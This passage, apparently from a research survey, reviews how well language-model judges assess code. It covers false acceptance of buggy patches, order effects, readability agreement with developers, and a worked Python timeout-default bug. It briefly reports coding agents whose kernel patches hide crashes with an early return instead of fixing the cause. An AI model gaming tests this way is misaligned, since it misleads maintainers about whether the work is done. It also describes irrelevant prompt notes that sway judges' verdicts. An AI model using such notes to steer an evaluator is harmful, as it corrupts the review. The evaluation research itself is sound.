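GPT-4-turbo did far better on bugs that the researchers had planted. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT models had accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a small artificial bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the buggy Python versions, but it also rejected 36% of the harmless ones, even though they behaved the same as the functions it had accepted. Its Youden index was 0.61, compared with 0.11 on the original Python set. Part of the improvement must come from starting with functions that the judge had already accepted,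 but the result still suggests that planted bugs are easier to spot than the mistakes models make when they write code. A team that tests its judge only on planted bugs will probably overrate it.

Crupi and colleagues also report that the judges were biased against code written by people, perhaps because it looks less natural to a model, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. They measured bias as the judge's average verdict minus the average test result. All the human-written functions had passed their tests, so the measure could only be zero or negative. GPT-4-turbo's score of −0.47 in Java means that it rejected 47% of the human-written methods, well above its 28% false rejection rate on all correct Java methods. However, the human-written code covers every problem, including those too hard for any of the models to solve, and the judges may have rejected more of it because code for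 harder problems is more difficult to assess.

### Picking the correct one of two

A judge has an easier task if it knows that exactly one of two candidates is correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 such pairs, built from programming contest problems. In code generation, the judge chooses between two solutions to a problem. In code repair, it also receives a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two fixes. In test writing, it chooses between two test cases, each an input and its expected output. A solution or fix counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests. Strong models wrote the candidates, so the errors are often subtle.

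The researchers tested 26 judges on every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Generation | Repair | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Prometheus-14B, fine-tuned as a judge | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% |

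The best judges were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Qwen3-8B, also a reasoning model, beat fine-tuned judges up to nine times its size. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 21 points higher on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so GPT-4-turbo's results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, which is newer than any model in the table, agreed strongly with an expert on whether written plans for solving contest problems were correct. It agreed less on how serious the errors were. It was grading prose and could compare each plan with a correct one, so it might do worse on code with no reference solution.

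A judge that picks correctly four times in five can still fail when there are several candidates. Jiang and colleagues also sampled five solutions per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct solution to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time on its own code.

Scoring the candidates separately worked much worse than comparing them. Ten of the judges scored each solution from 1 to 5 without seeing the other, and between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B, for instance, scored the correct solution higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and both the same in the rest. Developers usually review one patch at a time, so a judge's accuracy on pairs is weak evidence of how well it would do in their place.

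### Order and wording

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the two candidate solutions changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour whichever solution came second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Mittal and colleagues found that order also matters when judges predict which code developers prefer.

Wang and colleagues report a much larger order effect, but their figures can't all be right. BatchEval reportedly gave the same verdict in both orders on only 21% of the translation pairs, yet matched the people on 65% of all comparisons. A judge that changes its verdict with the order can match the people in at most one of the two orders, so BatchEval could not have matched them on more than 61%. Wang and colleagues may have counted BatchEval as consistent when it answered "first" in both orders, in which case a low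 figure would be a good sign.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) ran the most detailed test of prompt wording in *Bias in the Loop*. They used the code pairs from *CodeJudgeBench* unchanged, but added an irrelevant note about the first candidate to the prompt. For example, one note claimed that the first candidate was a refined revision of the second, and another that 90% of developers had preferred its style. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model. The table shows their accuracy on code generation.

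| Note about the first candidate | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct code first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct code second | GPT, correct code first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 88.9% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 89.2% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 84.2% |
| 90% of developers preferred the style | 58.3% | 47.2% | 73.8% |
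| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 70.0% |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first candidate about 92% of the time, whether or not that candidate was correct. Anyone who tested the model only with the correct code first would have concluded that the note made it an excellent judge. Even without a note, the model was close to guessing, since it chose the first candidate 61% of the time when that candidate was correct and 56% of the time when it was wrong.

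Qwen3-4B was much better at telling correct code from incorrect code, and the notes mostly changed which candidate it tended to choose. Without a note, it chose the first candidate 67.5% of the time when that candidate was correct and 24.6% when it was wrong, a gap of 43 points. When the note called that candidate refined, the figures rose to 76.7% and 34.5%, but the gap was still 42 points. These percentages exclude about half of the generation pairs, because Qwen3-4B often ran out of space before giving a verdict.

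The GPT model's results are harder to interpret because, to save money, the researchers tested it only with the correct code first. Its gains may therefore reflect only a preference for the candidate that the note praised. Its losses show that irrelevant wording can mislead a fairly accurate judge. The largest loss was in test writing, where a note that the first candidate included "rich formatting and engaging trivia" cut accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

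Zhao and colleagues also ran every prompt twice, with some randomness in the models' output, to see how often a judge repeated its verdict. Without a note, the GPT model repeated its verdict on 85% of pairs in code generation, 93% in repair and 70% in test writing. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so on only 50% in test writing, the rate expected from coin flips. The note about formatting and trivia raised the GPT model's consistency in test writing to 82% but lowered its accuracy, so a judge's consistency may come from a bias.

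## Why do judges accept patches with subtle bugs?

A judge that reads a patch without running it has to predict what the code will do. It compares the changed lines with the issue, and a patch that edits the right function in a familiar way usually looks like a fix. The bug may appear only on an input that the issue doesn't mention, or involve code in a file that the diff doesn't show. A short function often fits in the prompt with all the code it depends on, but a patch to a repository can depend on thousands of lines that aren't in the prompt.

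### A patch that misses a case

Suppose a program reads its settings from a file. A user reports that setting the timeout to 0 has no effect, because the program still waits 30 seconds. A coding agent submits this patch:

```diff
 def get_timeout(config):
-    return config.get("timeout") or 30
+    return config.get("timeout", 30)
```

The old line used Python's `or`, which treats 0 as false, so it replaced a timeout of 0 with 30. The new line returns 30 only if `config` has no entry called `timeout`. This is the usual way to write a default in Python, and it fixes the reported problem. But if a function in another file loads the settings and stores `None` for each one the user left out, the `timeout` entry always exists, and the new line returns `None` instead of 30 when the user hasn't set a timeout.

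| User's setting | Stored value | Old code returns | Patch returns | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Left out | `None` | 30 | `None` | 30 |

In many Python network libraries, a timeout of `None` means "wait forever", so programs whose users never changed the setting could now hang.

A judge that sees only the issue and the diff has good reason to accept this patch. To reject it, the judge would have to check whether `config` can contain `None`, which depends on the file that loads the settings. Rejecting on suspicion wouldn't be a good policy either, since the same diff is correct in a repository whose loader omits missing settings. The prompt would be identical for both repositories, so no judge could reliably give the right verdict in both.

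A test written for the issue would set the timeout to 0, get 0 back and pass. Even a test of the missing setting would pass if it called `get_timeout({})` directly, because that skips the loader. The tests would catch the bug only if someone had written one that loads a real settings file without a timeout. A maintainer who knows the loader would probably spot the problem quickly. They might also ask why the function that reads the retry count still has the same faulty `or`, which neither the issue nor its test covers.

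Some real patches pass tests but only hide a fault. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, describes agents that avoided a crash by making a function return early, without fixing the cause. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), researchers read 31 AI-written kernel patches that prevented a crash. They considered 10 plausibly correct and 7 helpful but incomplete, while the other 14 had little in common with the developers' fix. A judge might do better than a crash test on such patches, because an unexplained early return is visible in the diff.

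Running the code catches other errors that a reader can miss. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) compared the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, with the results of running patches for security vulnerabilities. The verdicts matched the results for 76% to 81% of the patches. The judges can miss even a plain syntax error. Judges also report errors that don't exist. Shi and colleagues found five rejections citing compilation errors in patches that had already passed their tests.

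### Error rates on real issues

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for whole patches. It covers 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which differed mainly in the model and its settings. All of them used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold (the software that lets a language model run commands in a repository). Li took each submission's patches for the same 250 issues and used the recorded test results as execution labels.

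The judges saw only the repository's name, the issue and the patch. They couldn't run anything or see the tests, the golden patch or the rest of the code. Li asked the judges for two to five sentences of reasoning, a verdict and a probability. Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after about 87% of the patches, so the main analysis covers the 8,743 patches that the other three all judged. The table gives medians across the 35 agents.

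| Judge | Median false acceptance | Range across agents | Median false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini typically accepted about two-thirds of the patches that failed the tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer, partly because it was stricter and partly because it was better at distinguishing patches that failed from those that passed. Its Youden index, calculated from the medians, is roughly 0.38, compared with 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini.

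For an agent whose patches pass the tests 60% of the time, the median rates imply the following results per 100 patches.

| Judge | Patches accepted | Accepted patches that fail | Raw agreement with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 40% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81 | 33% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 34% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 63 | 26% | 71% |

If a team merged every patch that GPT-5 mini accepted, a third of the merged patches would still fail, compared with 40% with no judge.

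Random variation in the judges' answers explains little of this. When Li later sent some of the same prompts again, the judges repeated 88% to 92% of their verdicts. The false acceptance rate must be somewhat higher on patches that contain code, because the sample included 271 empty patches, where the agent had submitted no change, and every judge rejected all of them.

### Why stronger agents' failures get through more often

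Judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from agents that solved more issues, so the wide ranges across agents aren't mainly noise. Stronger agents fail on different issues from weaker ones, so comparing their false acceptance rates directly could mislead. Li therefore compared how often judges accepted each agent's failed patches and other agents' failed patches on the same issue, and checked whether the difference rose with the agent's overall success rate.

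All three judges tended to accept failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents, with rank correlations of 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but that increase was smaller, so the judges became worse at separating good patches from bad ones as the agents improved.

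A likely explanation is that better agents avoid the mistakes that show in a diff. In the timeout example, a weak agent might edit the wrong function or break the syntax, and a judge would notice. A strong agent would write the tidy one-line default, and its error would be in how that line interacts with the loader. Li's data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the agents differ in many ways besides strength.

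Persuasive descriptions of the patches can't explain the pattern, since the judges in the main analysis never saw any. In a separate randomised experiment with 21 of the agents and 100 issues, Li added the agent's final message to the judges' prompt. False acceptance changed by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, none distinguishable from zero. The experiment rules out a large average effect from these short messages, but not from an agent's full record of its work.

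The judges also accepted fewer failed patches on easier issues, meaning those that many other agents had solved. The estimated false acceptance rate was lower on issues that all the other agents solved than on issues that none of them solved, by 48 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. Adjusting for the agent and the repository reduced these differences to 20 to 24 points. Li had predicted the opposite, because judges of web-browsing agents had accepted failures more often on tasks that other agents could do.

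One reason may be that the right fix for an easy issue is usually obvious, so a wrong patch stands out. Another possible reason is that when no agent passes an issue's tests, the tests may require something the issue never mentions, in which case a judge that accepts a "failed" patch may be right.

After the original analysis, Li repeated the comparison on eight submissions labelled as using OpenHands, a different agent scaffold. Li kept the same judges, prompt and 250 issues, and all three judges gave verdicts on 1,981 patches. The average correlation between an agent's strength and false acceptance was 0.94, and it stayed above 0.9 when Li left out any one submission. On the same issues, the judges accepted the stronger four agents' failed patches more often than the weaker four's, by 18 to 28 points. So the pattern isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent. But the follow-up can't show whether it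 holds on other issues, and the eight submissions also differed in their models, dates and computing budgets. If the pattern is general, it complicates using a judge to compare an agent's new version with its old one.

### How many of the errors belong to the tests?

To estimate how often the tests were wrong rather than the judges, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 489 of the patches. Li gave the model the issue, the golden patch, the tests and the candidate patch, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.

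| Patches reviewed | Adjudicator disputed the test result |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests, at least two judges accepted | 41 of 175 (23%) |
| Passed the tests, at least two judges rejected | 86 of 175 (49%) |
| Failed the tests, all judges rejected | 2 of 69 (3%) |
| Passed the tests, all judges accepted | 2 of 70 (3%) |

In 18 of the 41 disputed failures, the adjudicator noted that the tests might be more specific than the issue. If the adjudicator is right, 49% of the sampled patches that count as false rejections contain a fault that the judges detected and the tests missed.

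Li used these results to adjust the error rates, which lowered each judge's average false acceptance by only 2 to 4 points, to 56.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 56.6% for GPT-5 mini and 34.3% for GPT-6 Sol. The change is small partly because a failed patch that turns out to be valid leaves the pool of bad patches altogether. The adjudicator also disputed failures from strong and weak agents at about the same rate, so mislabelled failures don't seem to explain why judges accept more from strong agents.

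This check is useful but weak, because GPT-5.5 is also a language model that reads patches without running them and may make the same mistakes as the judges. Its input also included the golden patch, which may have biased it against other valid fixes.

The study has other limitations. Li is its only author, and the code and individual verdicts are in private storage, so outsiders can't yet check the analysis. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, also helped design the study, write the code and draft the paper. Because SWE-bench is public, the judges may have been trained on its issues and golden patches. That would probably make them perform better than they would on new issues.

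The error rates also measure disagreement with tests, not with people. The prompt asked whether a patch fixed the problem in the way maintainers would expect and whether the tests would pass, but the labels record only whether the tests passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected only about 10 in every 100 passing patches. If maintainers refused about 50 of those 100, in line with METR's estimate, the model would accept at least 40 of the 50 they refused. Its false acceptance rate could therefore be even higher when measured against maintainers' decisions than against tests.

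### When the judge can see all the code

Judges can make the opposite error when the prompt contains everything they need. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 designs had a correct module and a buggy one, labeled by simulation. The judge saw the specification and one complete module at a time. The table shows results for five of the judges.

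| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. Their main fault was rejecting correct ones, often because they misapplied a rule of the language or invented a requirement that wasn't in the specification.

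The contrast with Li's results fits the idea that missing context causes false acceptance, but the two studies differ in other ways. Mahmud removed designs with incomplete specifications, whereas real issues are often vague. Most of the bugs also came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are much weaker than today's best coding agents. If weaker models make more obvious mistakes, as Li's findings suggest, that also made the judges' job easier. A cleaner test would give judges the same patches with and without the surrounding code.

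Mahmud's checks on the labels show how easily incorrect reference labels can exaggerate false acceptance. In six of the original 120 designs, the "buggy" module was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator worked. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the judges had apparently missed, so Mahmud removed them from the main results.

A judge can have a low false acceptance rate without understanding the bugs, because a model that rejects most code will catch most bugs by accident. Mahmud used other models to check the explanations behind 1,309 correct rejections, and a person reviewed every explanation those models labelled false. Across all judges, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. It rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

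Planted bugs were easier to catch than real ones. Mahmud tested the 12 judges on two buggy versions of each of 42 designs. One had a bug that a model had made while writing the module, and the other had a bug planted by changing a single operator in the correct version. In 504 verdicts on each kind, the judges missed the real bug 28 times (5.6%) and the planted bug 9 times (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, while a model's own mistake is surrounded by plausible-looking code. GPT-4-turbo's much better results on planted bugs in Python also suggest that they are easier to catch.

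### Judges and experts on the same bugs

Few published studies compare LLM judges with expert reviewers on the same seeded or real bugs. Agreement can be very high when the judge is given the answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether a tool's finding matched a known security vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 findings and agreed on all of them. The judge agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two. This task is much easier than reviewing a new patch, because the judge only has to match a description with known evidence.

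*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* comes closer to patch review. Its judge had about 90% accuracy against earlier manual comparisons of agents' patches with developers' fixes for 79 kernel bugs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases the judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right, was 83%. If "positive" means a patch that matches the developer's fix, these figures imply a false acceptance rate of no more than about 13%. That is far below Li's rates, but the standard also differed, because a patch had to do the same thing as a known fix.

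*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a judge that researchers tuned to filter out patches before engineers saw them, with the engineers' own preferences as the standard. The judge correctly rejected 72 patches that engineers considered unacceptable and wrongly rejected 11 acceptable ones, so about 87% of its rejections were right. That figure doesn't show what share of unacceptable patches the judge accepted. The researchers favoured reliable rejections to save reviewers' time and keep engineers' trust in the tool.

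Other comparisons with experts don't test individual verdicts. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without an issue report, had two models and human experts assess potential bugs. The models' assessments gave overall scores of 69 and 70, and the experts' gave 68. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because two reviewers who each confirm 68 of 100 potential bugs could still disagree on as many as 64 of them.

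In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used agents to plant bugs in machine learning code and then tested whether other agents could repair them. In a blind comparison, one human expert rated how realistic 30 of the bugs were and agreed with the model's broad rating on 27. A different judge used a record of the original change to decide whether each bug had been genuinely repaired, and the human check didn't cover those verdicts.

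Even so, the benchmark shows why running code can't replace review. One planted bug left the score at 0.953 on the validation data, which the agent could see, but cut it to 0.017 on the hidden test data. On tasks with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 92% of the original test score on average but fully repaired only 14% of the tasks, mainly because it often left some bugs in place.

Li has prepared a more direct comparison, in which two people would review 489 patches blind, but neither had supplied any labels when Li revised the paper to add the OpenHands results.

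## Do judges and developers prefer the same code for readability and design?

Two working versions of a method can differ in how clear their names are, how they divide up the work and how easy they are to change. Tests can't show which is better in these respects, and two studies from 2026 report very different results for LLM judges. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge matched human reviewers on 91.8% of Java refactorings. Mittal and colleagues found that even the best of 13 judges matched developers' choices on only 56% to 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The 91.8% comes from a sample in which the human answer was always the same, so the lower figures are a better guide to how judges handle ordinary code.

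### What developers chose while working

Mittal and colleagues collected about 500 real choices in each of three settings. For completions, an editor extension offered a user two ways to fill in code at the cursor. For edits, a user highlighted some code, wrote an instruction and picked one of two rewrites. For chat, a user compared two replies to a coding request. These choices reflect more than readability, because a user may reject a candidate for being wrong.

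| | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position-consistent accuracy | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) |
| Share of pairs behind that figure | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Best accuracy over all pairs | 60.8% (GRM-Gemma-2B) | 47.0% (PairRM) | 57.6% (GPT-5 mini) |
| Majority of a human panel, 30 pairs | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The second row is each judge's overall accuracy divided by its position-consistent accuracy, again assuming that inconsistent answers counted as wrong. GRM-Gemma-2B and PairRM are small reward models, which output a preference score instead of a written verdict. Swapping the order doesn't change their choices, so inconsistency doesn't lower their accuracy.

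On edits, the judges did little better than guessing. Skywork Critic, the best of the 13, scored 56.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 62%. The top score among that many judges is usually a little higher than the judge's true performance.

The last row shows how often the majority of a panel picked the same candidate as the original user. The panel did better than the best judge in every setting, but 30 pairs is a very small sample. The 95% intervals are about 66–93% for completions, 49–81% for edits and 52–83% for chat, and each includes the best judge's position-consistent accuracy. A single developer might also have done worse than the panel's majority.

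### What the judges weighed differently

Mittal and colleagues built TRACE to find out why judges and developers chose differently. It starts with a list of ways two candidates can differ. GPT-4o read 90 pairs from each setting, in batches of five, and described the differences. Three engineers also reviewed 30 pairs from each setting and wrote down why they preferred one candidate. A model then merged the overlapping descriptions into ten rubric items per setting, such as "explicitness and clarity" and "conciseness and simplicity".

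Next, GPT-5.1 compared the two candidates in every pair on each item. The score $s_i$ is 1 if the second candidate is better on item $i$, −1 if the first is better, and 0 if they are equal. GPT-5.1 scored each pair in both orders, and any score that depended on the order became 0. A repeat of the scoring had a correlation of 0.91 with the original.

TRACE then fits a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a two-way choice. In its simplest form, the model is

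$$\Pr(\text{second candidate chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 s_1 + \dots + \beta_{10} s_{10})}}$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ measures how much item $i$ affects the choice. TRACE fits the model once to the developers' choices and once to each judge's choices, using the same scores each time, and compares the coefficients. Suppose the coefficient for clarity is 1.0 for developers and 0.5 for a judge. If the second candidate is clearer and the two are otherwise equal, the model predicts that developers choose it 73% of the time and the judge 62%. TRACE calls a judge misaligned on an item if the 95% confidence interval for the judge's coefficient excludes the developers' coefficient.

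In completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code's logic matched the expected behaviour and too little to whether the code was explicit and clear. GPT-5's coefficient for clarity was 0.50 below the developers', and Prometheus 2's was 0.92 below. In chat, judges gave too much weight to detailed explanations of the code and too little to solutions that drew on knowledge of the user's domain.

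One completion pair shows the trade-off between logic and clarity. A programmer was writing a method, `stockSpan`, that counts, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a share price no higher than that day's. One completion handled every day in a single loop, while the other set the first day's answer explicitly and started the loop on the second day. GPT-5.1 scored the explicit version as clearer and the single loop as closer to the expected logic. Of the eight judges that gave a consistent answer, five chose the single loop, but the programmer chose the explicit version.

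For edits, the paper concludes that judges undervalue clarity. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B did give clarity significantly less weight than developers did, but Skywork Critic, the best judge on edits, gave it significantly more.

The results for individual judges are also less certain than they look. With 13 judges and ten items in each of three settings, TRACE makes 390 comparisons, so about 20 would be significant by chance at the 5% level. The paper lists 35 significant results, with 16 in completions, 13 in chat and six in edits. Chance alone would produce six or seven in each setting, so the number for edits is no higher than expected by chance.

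The test for individual judges treats the developers' coefficients as exact, although they are also estimates. If the sample overstated how much developers value clarity, every judge would seem to undervalue it. The completion results are still the most convincing, because five judges gave clarity significantly less weight than developers did and four gave the code's logic significantly more.

### Agreement on refactorings

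A refactoring changes how code is organised or named without changing what it does. Amorim and colleagues studied two common kinds in 146 pairs of Java methods, taken from before and after real commits. In 84 pairs, the developer had moved part of a method into a new method (Extract Method), and in the other 62, had renamed a variable. For each pair, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout chose the version they rated clearer and easier to maintain, or declared a tie.

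| | Chose the refactored version | Chose the original | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 134 (91.8%) | 9 (6.2%) | 3 (2.1%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 121 (82.9%) | 5 (3.4%) | 20 (13.7%) |

The study counted a verdict as agreement whenever the model chose the refactored version, because that was the human answer for all 146 pairs. A script that always answered "refactored" would therefore have scored 100%, higher than either model. Without pairs in which people preferred the original, the study can't show whether a judge would notice a refactoring that made the code worse. The original was always the first candidate, and the paper doesn't report swapping the order, so some of the agreement may come from a preference for the second position.

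It is unclear whether the human reviewers were expressing a preference. Amorim and colleagues kept only pairs for which two reviewers had agreed that the refactoring was correct, but a correct refactoring can still make code worse, for example by giving a variable a less suitable name. The paper reports that the reviewers rated the refactored versions superior, but in one of its examples, from the Cyberduck project, they rejected the refactored version because it added redundancy.

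The reported agreement between the two models is also too high. The paper gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, but the value calculated from its counts is about 0.09. The models gave the same verdict on 115 of the 146 pairs, or 79%, but they would have agreed on about 77% by chance because both nearly always chose the refactored version.

Four researchers read the 33 pairs on which at least one model had failed to choose the refactored version, and identified four causes.

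| Cause of disagreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model ignored how the method depended on other code | 13 |
| The model drew a broad conclusion from a small change | 10 |
| The model treated tidy style or naming as better design | 8 |
| The model misread the prompt or evaluated the wrong code | 2 |

Judges and developers disagreed on 24 of the 84 Extract Method pairs (29%) and 9 of the 62 renames (15%). The higher rate for extracted methods makes sense, because evaluating one requires understanding how it works with the code around it. For example, in a case from the Graal project, GPT-5 mini chose the original code on the grounds that the new method might lose functionality, but the method only gathered repeated checks in one place.

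In some of the examples in this analysis, a model praises refactored code despite a design flaw. In one from the game engine Terasology, the models approved of a new method that exposed an internal graphics constant to the rest of the program. The scoring rule counts such verdicts as agreement, so the 91.8% may include choices that the researchers considered badly reasoned.

### Readability scores from models and people

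Other researchers have asked models to score one piece of code at a time and compared the scores with people's ratings. Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested ten models, including GPT-4o and six small open models, on 656 snippets. The Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. These correlations seem to combine all ten models, so the best model may have done better. The models were also more lenient than the human raters, rating 65.0% of the snippets readable compared with 43.7%.

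Newer models agree with people more closely. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,100 pieces of code from six datasets, three of which Ouédraogo's team had also used. They averaged three scores per item from each model. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings for both models and for Posnett's 2011 formula, which combines the number of lines, the entropy of the text and a measure based on counts of operators and operands.

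| Dataset | Items | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Posnett's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP | 17 programs | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Schnappinger | 304 classes | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| JetBrains | 119 snippets | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Dorn | 360 snippets | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Scalabrino | 200 methods | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Buse | 100 snippets | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

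On average, GPT-6.1 Sol matched people's ratings about as well as a formula that doesn't understand the code. This is largely because of the Buse dataset, where the formula did very well and both models did badly. Without Buse and the tiny MBJP set, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 0.57 and the formula averages 0.48. Formulas aren't dependable either. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* found that none of the existing formulas it tested correlated significantly with developers' ratings.

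Wang and Barr also built their own formula, which combines simple measurements of the code with small language models' estimates of how predictable its names and values are. It averaged 0.63 to 0.64, but they chose its components using the same six datasets, so it may do worse on new data.

The human raters in these datasets weren't all experienced developers. According to Ouédraogo and colleagues, computer science students rated the Buse and Scalabrino code, while more than 5,000 developers rated the Dorn code. A maintainer might agree with a model rather than the students on some snippets.

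A model can mention readability problems and still give a high score, as GPT-6.1 Sol did with one Buse snippet. The code has three statements, with a variable called `p`, unexplained `false` arguments and a very long final call. Human raters gave it an average of 2.6 out of 5, which put it among the least readable 16% of the dataset. GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned all three problems but gave the code 18 out of 20. Similarly, TRACE found that judges gave clarity less weight than developers did when evaluating completions.

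### Obvious and subtle differences

A judge's agreement can range from under 70% to over 90% depending on how researchers choose the pairs. Wang and Barr tested the same two models on code they had deliberately made less readable. They took 200 classes from well-maintained Java and Python projects and applied 13 kinds of change, one at a time. The table shows how often GPT-6.1 Sol scored the altered version lower than the original.

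| Change | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Added unrelated or unreachable code | 100% | 96% |
| Removed line breaks and spacing | 100% | 92% |
| Shortened, scrambled or replaced names | 99% | 95% |
| Rewrote `for` loops as `while` loops | 95% | 100% |
| Removed comments | 91% | 88% |
| Split numbers into sums, or removed variables used only once | 87% | 84% |
| Wrote numbers in hexadecimal, or inverted conditions | 75% | 83% |
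| All changes | 95.5% | 92.7% |

For comparison, a Spearman correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-6.1 Sol would put two randomly chosen items in the same order as people about 69% of the time, if both sets of scores follow bell curves. Both tests used the same model, so the difference must come from the code and the reference. Wang and Barr explain that scrambled names and injected code make the worse version obvious, whereas unmodified programs differ in subtler ways. The table fits that explanation, since the rate was lowest for some of the least noticeable changes in Java. But the researchers assumed that every change made the code worse, and nobody asked people to compare the altered versions with the originals. Some developers might not mind an inverted condition.

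A judge that prefers new code also has an advantage on pairs taken from before and after a change. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025), 45 people compared 51 methods with versions that language models had rewritten to fix a maintainability problem. Most raters preferred the new version in 35 pairs (69%) and the original in 7 (14%), and the other 9 were ties or had no majority. This sample includes pairs on which people disagreed, so it gives a more realistic estimate of how often people prefer the new version.

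GPT-5 mini chose the newer version in 92% of the refactoring pairs. If it chose the newer version that often in these 51 pairs, without regard to the code, it would match the majority in about 64% of them, which is within the 56% to 68% range of the best judges in TRACE. A preference for new code could therefore produce high agreement in one study and mediocre agreement in another. GPT-5 mini probably does better than that preference alone would, but the refactoring study can't show how much better.

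### Weak human preferences

Judges may also disagree with people because the people had no strong preference. When two candidates are about equally good, a user's choice is close to random, and neither a judge nor another developer can predict it. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) found that up to a third of evaluations in existing readability datasets were self-contradictory. The refactoring study removed at least some of the doubtful cases by keeping only pairs on which both reviewers agreed.

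TRACE's results partly support this explanation. Edits had the lowest agreement for both the human panel and the best judge. If the panel's 66.7% is close to the best anyone can do, Skywork Critic's 56.1% is a smaller failure than it seems. Completions had the highest agreement for both. For completions, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the user had chosen the second candidate, to exclude people who accept the first without looking at the other. The remaining users had probably compared the two, so their choices may reflect stronger preferences.

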